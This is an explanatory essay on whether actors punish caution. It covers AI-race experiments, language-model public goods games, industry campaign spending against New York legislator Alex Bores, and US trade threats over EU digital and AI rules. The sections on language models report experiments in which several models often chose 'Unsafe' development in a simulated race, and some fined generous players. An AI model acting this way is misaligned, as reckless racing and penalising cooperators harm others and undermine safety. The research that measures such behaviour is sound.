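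Only players who finished first, alone or tied, risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Suppose Ruth and Felix race for nine rounds and Ruth always chooses Safe. The table shows their average earnings, calculated from these rules.

| Felix's choices | Ruth earns | Felix earns, 10% cap | Felix earns, 60% cap | Felix earns, 90% cap |
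|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | 8.6 | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |

Felix wins the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, which leaves Ruth about 50 units worse off. This is ordinary competition rather than punishment, because he profits from the choice and would make it against any rival who was level with him.

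Against Ruth, a strategy called "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" would also open with Unsafe and then play Safe. A player using it chooses Unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. Despite its name, the strategy does not involve fining cooperators. Fernández Domingos and Han included it in an evolutionary model of the race, where it was the most common strategy under the 60% cap. With a 10% cap, players who always chose Unsafe did best. With a 90% cap, the most successful players opened with Safe and then copied their rival.

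The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often they chose Unsafe, but choices in the gambling task did not predict this.

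The researchers added the 10% cap later, after players didn't behave as the original model predicted. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time under that cap, a statistically significant difference from the other two caps. But these players took part months later and came from a different mix of countries, with South Africans making up 69% of them, compared with 23% under the 60% cap. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the caps made no significant difference from the second round on.

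### How people responded to a safe rival

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last choice. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. People who had been choosing Unsafe were also more likely to switch to Safe when their rival had just chosen Safe. In the preregistered type of regression, the effect of the rival's choice was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

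The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

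If people resented a cautious rival, a rival's Safe choice should have been followed by more Unsafe choices, but it was followed by fewer. This doesn't show goodwill, though, since a player whose rival is moving slowly has less need to hurry. The researchers also warn that a player's choices depend on the whole history of the race, so the link between one choice and the next may not be causal.

Another difference from a public goods game, and one that matters for AI, is that a setback in the race hurts only the player who suffers it, so Ruth's caution doesn't protect Felix from an accident. It helps him only by making her easier to beat and raising his earnings by 0.4 units per round. People might treat a cautious rival differently if her caution also made them safer.

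### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%.

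Pham and colleagues also tested which facts best predicted each player's next choice, because an average reveals little about how a model treats a cautious rival. The rival's last choice accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on who was ahead. Because GPT-5-nano responded so little to its rival's choices, it was neither rewarding caution nor retaliating against it.

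The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 43%, but that is misleading. The model almost always chose Unsafe under the 10% cap and almost never did under the 90% cap. Because both copies followed this pattern, each one's choices could be predicted from the other's even if neither was responding to the other.

Two of OpenAI's smaller models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 16% and 27% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily as the group grew. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these results can't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

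It is also unclear how well models understand the race. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the race better, but a sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that they do.

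Instructions affected models' choices much more than attitudes to risk affected people's. Pham and colleagues told each model how willing the executive it represented was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. A company using such an agent could therefore change how it competes by rewriting a sentence, and observers who saw the agent under one set of instructions would learn little about how it would behave under another.

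### Language models that can fine each other

Testing whether language models punish generous players requires a game that allows punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the one that Herrmann and colleagues had run with students. The players were models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which differ mainly in size. Their names give the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, so the 7B model has about 7 billion.

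The targeting slope in the table is how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed. A positive slope means that more generous players were punished more.

| Model | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
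| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Adding fines lowered final contributions for every model, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, fines raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Over the whole game, the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models fined high contributors more than low contributors, while the 32B model did the opposite.

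Fines on generous players can't fully explain why contributions were lower when fines were available. The largest drop was in the 3B model, whose fines were almost unrelated to how much players gave. Even the 32B model, which aimed its fines at low contributors, gave slightly less. Teo attributes the drop to the economic cost of the fines. Another possibility is that the models didn't learn from being fined. In the game without fines, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose from round to round, while people's fell. Teo takes this as a sign that the models weren't revising their expectations of one another.

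The models don't seem to fine others out of revenge either. How heavily a model was fined in one round barely predicted how much it fined others in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). The 1.5B and 14B models also fined generous players in the first round, before anyone had been fined. The 7B model did the reverse in that round and began to target high contributors only later, so the models that look antisocial overall don't share one pattern.

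The slopes also measure something slightly different from antisocial punishment, because they compare the targets with one another, while Herrmann and colleagues' definition compares each target with the player who imposed the fine. If a model that gave 15 tokens fined a model that gave 12 more heavily than one that gave 5, the slope would be positive, but neither fine would be antisocial because both targets gave less than the punisher.

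Teo treats the targeting results as tentative because the slopes changed considerably with the wording of the instructions. He tested four names for the same fine: "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment". The wording sometimes changed contributions a lot, but the harshest word didn't consistently lower them. The 14B model's final contribution was 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points". With "fee", the 7B model gave 16.0 tokens, slightly more than it gave without fines.

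A second problem is that a program converted the models' text replies into numbers and recorded a fine of zero when it couldn't read a reply, so the models may have imposed more fines than it recorded. Teo expects this to have had little effect on the slopes. That is reasonable if unreadable replies were equally common however much the other players had given, but less so otherwise.

### Newer models and other tests

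Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, but a newer test also found that fines often fail to help. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open-weight models through several games, including a public goods game with the same payoffs and price of fines. Adding fines lowered final contributions in four of nine models, by up to 53% of the amount each player could spend. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on fines, and two models from the newer Qwen3 family never fined anyone. These drops don't by themselves show that the models targeted generous players, since contributions in Teo's 3B game also fell without such targeting.

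Wording also affected results in experiments other than Teo's. In Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, ran a public goods game with paid deductions on four language models. They added one sentence about how to behave to each player's profile. Different sentences expressing the same dislike of inequality could push the results in opposite directions, and moving a sentence within the profile could also change its effect.

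Some models may prefer rewarding to punishing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let groups of seven agents choose between a game with no sanctions and one in which they could reward or punish each other. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, while a token spent on punishment took away 3. In the human experiment they used for comparison, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model punished less often than it rewarded. GPT-4o almost never punished, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B punished about once for every 20 rewards. The highest ratio of punishments to rewards, 0.88, came from a single run of o3-mini.

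Those tests ran between January and March 2025 on models that are now long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The ratio of punishments to rewards also doesn't show who received them. A model that punished only once, but chose the most generous player, would have a ratio close to zero.

Agents may also leave punishment to a central authority. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language models discussed what rules their group should adopt, in 30 runs across three simulated environments. They often proposed penalties, but only ones that the simulation or an overseer would impose. They never proposed that one agent should reduce another's payoff at its own expense. A rule that came out of a simulated evolutionary process did rely on this kind of punishment. Agents that don't propose it when writing rules may still use it when a game offers the option, as several of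 Teo's models did.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested an AI race in which players can pay to harm a safe rival. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest future experiments and language-model simulations of AI developers' decisions. Adding fines to the existing race would be simple, but a useful test would need several other changes.

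- **Fines that take money, not progress.** If Felix could pay to push Ruth back a step, he might do it to win the 100-unit prize. That would be an investment, whereas a fine on her earnings wouldn't help him win.
- **At least three players.** With only one rival, Felix can't choose whom to fine. If he faced one Safe and one Unsafe rival, his choice would be more revealing.
- **A shared danger.** Unsafe choices should increase the chance of an accident that hurts everyone, so that a Safe player protects the people who might fine her.
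- **Rivals at the same point in the race.** Safe players tend to fall behind. Experimenters would need to compare Safe and Unsafe rivals who had taken the same number of steps, or they might mistake hostility toward the leader for hostility toward risk-taking.

The experimenters could also require some players, chosen at random, to play Safe in every round, and tell everyone else about this requirement. This would test how people treat a constrained actor that can't be pressured to change. If people fined these players less than those who chose Safe freely, they might be using fines to change rivals' behaviour, or they might resent caution only when it is voluntary. If they fined both groups equally, they would probably have another motive, such as rivalry or a wish to discourage the remaining players from choosing Safe.

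The same experiment with language models would need several wordings of the instructions and a check that each model could understand the race. It would also need to mix different models, because a cautious player among copies of the same model mostly meets other cautious players, and there may be few chances to see how a reckless player treats it.

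## Is campaign spending against AI safety laws a form of antisocial punishment?

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety law, lost a congressional primary in June 2026 after technology investors and an OpenAI executive funded about $8 million of advertising against him. The advertising was retaliation for his law, but it probably wasn't antisocial punishment by the four-part test. Its backers could reasonably hope to recoup the money if it frightened other legislators, and the law burdens AI companies more than it burdens Bores.

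### From fighting a bill to fighting its author

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have set safety rules for the most advanced AI models. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill over concerns that it would stifle innovation and was too broad (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). OpenAI and Meta won without having to remove the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, from office.

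Newsom later signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. Bores's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, became law in New York that December. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia kept campaigning on AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill, and he won his state Senate race in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

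Opponents of AI safety laws launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the network was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws.

By the end of March 2026, four people had given $75 million of the lead committee's $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. By November these four and the firm had given $125 million, as Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

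Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's spending tracker, the network's main aim is a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. The network copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Fairshake builds up a huge fund, punishes candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and gives money to allies in both parties.

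### What each side spent on Bores

Bores was running in Manhattan for the seat of a retiring Democrat, Jerry Nadler, and NOTUS calls him the network's first target. In late 2025 the network released an ad attacking his support for AI regulation. Its next ad attacked him for his earlier job at the data company Palantir, which he says he left over its work on immigration enforcement. Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging false statements, but the group continued its campaign, City & State (2026) reported. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's funders.

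Sledge reports that the rival AI networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Less than 40% of that went to opposing him.

| Group | Position on Bores | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For | $13.2 million or $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90 million by early June |
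| Dream NYC | For | $0.58 million by early June |

The first figure comes from election filings compiled in Transformer's *Think Big*. For Jobs and Democracy PAC, Citation Needed's *Public First* gives a lower total than Transformer does, and Sledge's $21.3 million is consistent with the lower one. The early June figures are also from Transformer. Rogelberg counts all the groups that favour AI safety rules and puts their support for Bores at $19 million. By any of these counts, the AI groups spent more on helping him than on attacking him.

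Jobs and Democracy PAC's help for Bores came late. Think Big reported spending $6.47 million on the race in a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on 10 June. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported $3.90 million the same day. At least two-thirds of its money for Bores was therefore reported less than two weeks before the vote on 23 June, or afterwards. For most of the campaign, voters would have seen more AI-industry money against him than for him.

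Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. He had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

### The November election

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most of the Republicans supported by either AI super PAC network also lost.

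White's own tally looks worse for the industry, but it also includes crypto. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), she counted twelve competitive races with results by 4 November and found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. AI super PACs accounted for only $79 million of the $250 million the two industries spent over the whole election cycle, so these results may reflect crypto money more than AI money.

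The losses don't clearly show what voters think about AI safety either. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026) finds in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats in important races. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters who oppose data centres because they worry about electricity bills or water may have no opinion on whether developers should publish safety plans.

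Most of this spending was not punishment in any case. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in spending by Leading the Future across 50 races, 78% of it in support of candidates. Essentially all the rest went against Bores, the only candidate Think Big opposed, so if the network meant to punish legislators for writing safety laws, it did so in only one race.

### The money on the other side

Public First, the network behind Jobs and Democracy PAC, wants stronger AI safeguards and has close ties to Anthropic. Transformer reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. But according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic barred its first $20 million from being used to influence federal elections, and disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions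 by government contractors. Sledge describes a similar condition on Anthropic's giving in general.

Public First Action passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. If none of that came from Anthropic, it came from donors whom the nonprofit doesn't have to name. The restriction may also matter less than it seems, because when a company pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend its other donations on elections. Anthropic's employees also gave about $3.15 million directly to the Public First super PAC, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

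Leading the Future also hides the source of some of its money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, reports that the group has an affiliated nonprofit with undisclosed donors and routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

If Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, as its critics say, its spending is also an investment, and Bores's supporters can't claim that they alone in the race were paying for a public good. Whatever Anthropic's motives, money that helps a candidate offsets some of the damage from an attack and isn't punishment. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, presented the spending that way in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), promising that "no elected official will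 stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

Public First has also attacked candidates, spending about $740,000 against Daniel Franzese, a Republican running for a House seat in Florida, and $599,445 against another Republican, Timothy Gabriel Evans. In the Florida race, it spent a similar sum supporting one of Franzese's rivals, Scott Singer. Attacking one candidate to help another is ordinary politics, so calling it prosocial punishment would require evidence about why Public First preferred Singer.

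The Guardrails Alliance is harder to classify. This super PAC also favours stronger AI rules and bought ads for Bores in June. In October it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, names them as Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California.

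The attacks on the three candidates could be prosocial punishment only if the candidates had done less for AI safety than their attackers. That may be true, but the group chose them because of who supported them, and candidates can't stop a super PAC from backing them. The attacks aren't quite counter-punishment either, because the candidates hadn't punished anyone. Technology workers' pressure on Greg Brockman is closer to counter-punishment, since he had helped pay for the attack on Bores. Curi reports that after this pressure, Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future.

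### Applying the four-part test

The attack on Bores cost its backers money, and there is good evidence that they chose him because of his law. The network's first ad was about AI regulation, and Brown and colleagues write that his legislation had angered the group. The switch to Palantir is weak evidence against this, because advertisers use whatever subject they think will move voters, whatever their own reasons for paying. Koltai, whose investigation covered more than 300 online video campaigns, found that ads from both networks often didn't mention AI.

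The network's treatment of similar politicians fits this view less well. Lasher had co-sponsored the same law, and Leading the Future spent nothing to stop him. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, was also running for Congress in 2026, and the network left him alone. Supporting a state safety law was therefore not enough to provoke an attack. Bores may have made a better example because he had written a new law and might lose, or the network may not have wanted a second fight like the first. Either explanation is compatible with the network punishing Bores for the law.

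It is less clear that the target contributed more than the punisher. Bores risked his career and spent years on legislation that may protect people who did nothing for it. By that measure he contributed more than Andreessen or Brockman. But the RAISE Act itself places no burden on Bores, while it requires work from OpenAI and other large developers and penalises those that break its rules.

A legislator who writes such a law is therefore partly like Ruth when she puts 20 tokens in the pot and partly like Ruth when she threatens to fine Felix for giving nothing. Felix's response to that threat is closer to counter-punishment than to antisocial punishment. He might also fairly complain that Ruth was offering his tokens rather than her own.

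### Whether the attack could pay for itself

Lobbying that pays for itself isn't antisocial punishment, but the spending against Bores was a poor investment as a way to change New York law. The RAISE Act was already law, and his defeat in a congressional primary couldn't repeal it. His defeat also left Lasher, another supporter of the law, in the running for the seat.

The spending makes more sense as a warning. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He thinks Leading the Future's message was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Bores made a similar argument in an article for The Nation, *Alex Bores*, saying that his race would show other politicians whether anyone could restrain AI. Bores had an obvious interest in describing his race this way, but Kovacevich had less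 reason to, since his trade group represents technology companies.

A warning can cost little compared with what it might save. Suppose that similar laws in other states would cost the network's backers $500 million in total. An attack costing $8.16 million would then break even if it lowered the chance of those laws by about 1.6 percentage points (8.16/500). The $500 million is invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, but investors who have each put $25 million into politics could easily believe it is that large. Deterrence sounds like the most hostile explanation of the attack, but it makes the attack look more like an investment and less like antisocial punishment. The usual free-rider problem didn't prevent the attack, because four donors were rich enough to pay for nearly all of it themselves.

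Leading the Future gives a more principled reason for its spending. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Complying with dozens of different state laws would cost developers money without necessarily making anyone safer, and someone who believes this can oppose the RAISE Act in good faith. The federal government has pressed states to hold back on regulating AI partly for the same reason.

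But Bores was trying to leave a state legislature for Congress, where the network says AI rules should be made, so a preference for federal law can't by itself explain why it spent more against him than on any other candidate in the country. It might have expected him to defend state laws against a federal override. NOTUS also reports that he wanted new federal rules on AI development, chatbots and data centres, so the network may have objected to how strict he was. Rogelberg notes that a slow-moving Congress favours Leading the Future. If Congress blocked state laws and then passed nothing, developers would face hardly any rules nationwide.

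If the donors spent money to get a demanding federal law passed, that would be good evidence of sincerity, because the law would cost their companies money. Without such evidence, self-interest better explains their choice of target, though a donor can easily be both sincere and self-interested. An investor who expects to lose money from a law has a strong motive to believe the arguments against it.

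### Whether it backfired

Some of Bores's allies think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. In the notation of the games, K was $8.16 million and P is unknown. If Calvin is right, P was negative, meaning the punishment helped its target, which was impossible in the experiments.

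Calvin is not a neutral source, and the polls don't settle the question. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that each network had a poll suggesting its own ads were working. Bores would have become better known during the campaign even without attack ads, and the attack brought in donors who paid for a great deal of advertising in his favour. Even if that advertising caused most of his rise, it is unclear whether to credit the attack that provoked it. Bloomberg's money for Lasher makes the effect of the ads against Bores even harder to isolate.

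The attack seems to have hurt the network in other ways. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, and its organisers attributed the surge to anger at spending against candidates who favour regulation. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

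None of this shows whether the warning worked. Most of the legislators it was meant for were not candidates Leading the Future opposed, and election results don't show whether a senator quietly dropped a bill. Someone considering an AI safety bill could conclude from the June results that the industry will spend millions to end her career, or that its opposition will make her famous and attract even more money to her side. Lasher's victory suggests a third lesson, that it is safer to co-sponsor such a bill than to be its lead sponsor.

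Win rates are also easy to misread because they don't show what would have happened without the spending. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), White points out that the industries' super PACs went undefeated in races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. A network can raise its win rate by backing safe incumbents, or lower it by entering difficult races where its money does more good.

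The bills that legislators introduce would be better evidence. Researchers could compare state legislators who are preparing to run for Congress with colleagues who aren't, before and after the attack on Bores. If the prospective candidates began to avoid sponsoring AI safety bills while the others continued, the warning probably worked. Public anger about AI would affect both groups, so it would be less likely to distort the comparison. Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, so the first useful figures should be available in 2027.

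## Do governments retaliate against other governments for regulating AI?

Since 2025 the United States has repeatedly threatened the European Union with penalties over its digital rules, but nearly all the threats were about competition law, content rules or digital taxes. American officials also urged the EU to suspend its AI law, but no penalty seems to have followed. The clearest pressure over AI laws is inside the United States, where President Trump ordered lawsuits and funding conditions against states that pass them.

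### What the United States threatened

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also regulates general-purpose models, on which developers build other products. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, objecting to a voluntary code of practice for developers of these models. According to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), American officials called the code too burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole Act until it had dealt with their concerns. American companies were less hostile. In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025), an official in the Commission's AI Office said the companies' attitude to the code hadn't changed since Trump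 took office.

The threats of penalties came in response to other decisions.

| Date | American threat or penalty | What it responded to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Trade investigation | €2.95 billion antitrust fine on Google |
| December 2025 | Fees or restrictions on European service companies | €120 million fine on X under the Digital Services Act, and other digital rules |
| December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | Moderation of online content |
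| June 2026 | 100% tariff | Digital services taxes |
| July 2026 | Trade investigation and a "substantial" tariff | €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act |

The Washington Times (2025) reported the first of these threats, and Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported the one over digital services taxes. The Digital Services Act covers online content and advertising, and the Digital Markets Act sets competition rules for the largest platforms.

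The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) made the first December threat eleven days after the fine on X that TechInformed describes. MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025) reports that USTR warned it would take a similar approach to other countries that adopted an "EU-style strategy". USTR also named European companies that operate freely in the American market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral among them.

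A week later, the State Department announced the visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four people from groups that campaign against online hatred and disinformation. Breton had overseen work on the AI Act, but the State Department accused him and the others of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

Trump made the July 2026 threat the day after the Commission fined Google. He wrote that his post should serve as notice of an immediate investigation (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Three days later, the formal procedures were still pending (TrendForce, 2026, *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU*). The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also attacked the fine (USTR, 2026, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*). He complained about the Digital Markets Act and a state-backed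 loan to Airbus, but did not mention the AI Act.

In November 2026, the United States proposed a tariff on the EU over a different complaint, excess manufacturing capacity. USTR (2026) found such excess capacity in 14 economies, and Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) confirms that the EU is one of them. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 冯's *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (2026) reports that the proposed rate for the EU is 15%, which matches the ceiling the two sides agreed in July 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the investigation behind the tariff as part of an effort to rebuild earlier tariffs, which the Supreme Court had struck down. The EU would therefore probably face this tariff even if it had no digital rules.

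### How a Section 301 case works

Most of these tariff threats rely on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the American government penalise foreign trade practices it considers unfair. The investigation of France's digital services tax, whose dates appear in USTR's *Section 301* timeline, went through these steps:

1. USTR opened the case in July 2019, on the president's instructions.
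2. It took evidence at a public hearing on 19 August.
3. It published a report on the tax on 2 December. The legal question was whether the tax was unreasonable or discriminatory and burdened or restricted American commerce.
4. It asked for comments on a proposed penalty and held another hearing on 7 January 2020.
5. It could then impose tariffs or other restrictions, or hold them back while the two governments negotiated.

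The US Trade Representative usually has 12 months to complete an investigation. The United States eventually suspended its retaliation over digital taxes in favour of international tax talks, which have produced no results so far, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). White & Case's *US Trade Representative Initiates Section 301 Investigation of France's Digital Services Tax* (2019) notes that the United States could instead have taken France to the World Trade Organization. Under Section 301, the government that brings the complaint also decides whether it is justified.

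The legal question is about American commerce, so USTR doesn't have to weigh a rule's cost to American companies against its benefit to everyone else. It could penalise an AI law that made every country safer if it judged the law unfair to American developers. The penalty can also fall on an unrelated industry. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French champagne and wine over the digital tax, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (冯, 2026).

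### Pressure on other countries

The Korea Times (2026) reported that in April 2026 U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told a congressional committee he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU. According to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative* (2026), he pointed to France, which had put on hold a plan to raise its digital tax to 6%. Canada conceded more, dropping its digital tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

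The US went beyond threats in Brazil's case. USTR opened a Section 301 investigation in July 2025, and a year later its *Public Hearing on Proposed Responsive Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2026) announced hearings on a penalty. Digital trade and payment services were one of the investigation's six subjects, alongside ethanol and illegal deforestation, so a penalty would be hard to attribute to Brazil's digital rules alone.

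AI appears in USTR's annual list of foreign trade barriers, but safety rules are a small part of it. Melinda St. Louis of the consumer group Public Citizen, a critic of the list, examined the 2026 edition in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (2026) and found nine jurisdictions' digital competition laws and eight jurisdictions' digital taxes. The list also included the EU's AI Act and the AI policies of five other jurisdictions, but most of those five entries were about efforts to build up a local AI industry. For example, the American government objected to Japan's subsidies and to South Korea's preference for domestic suppliers, objections it might have raised even if nobody had ever proposed a safety law.

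### Did pressure delay the AI Act?

The EU later postponed part of the AI Act. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the change as a simplification. The American government had asked for a pause 15 months earlier, but others asked for one too.

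Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that 50 European business leaders called in July 2025 for a two-year delay to the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Mistral was one of the companies behind the appeal. Five months later it was on USTR's list of possible targets, so American retaliation for European regulation could have hurt a company that had asked for a delay to the EU's AI rules.

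The other explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late. Standards turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, into tests that a company can run. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines, which would have left companies without an agreed way to comply. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it linked the new start date to the availability of standards, although the final law sets fixed dates.

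The availability of standards best explains which rules the EU postponed. American officials and European executives also wanted to delay the rules for general-purpose models, but those rules took effect on schedule in August 2025. Developers had guidance to follow because the code of practice for those rules had come out three weeks earlier, according to King & Spalding (2025). This evidence isn't conclusive, because the rules for general-purpose models already applied by November 2025 and would have been harder to postpone.

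The standards were already late in July 2025, when the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier insisted, "There is no stop the clock" (Lewis Silkin, 2025). By November, the Commission had changed its position. The standards had slipped further, but the EU had also signed a trade deal with the United States and received the September tariff threat. In March 2025, some European lawmakers who had helped write the Act had already told Fortune (2025) that they feared the Commission would water it down under pressure from American companies and Trump.

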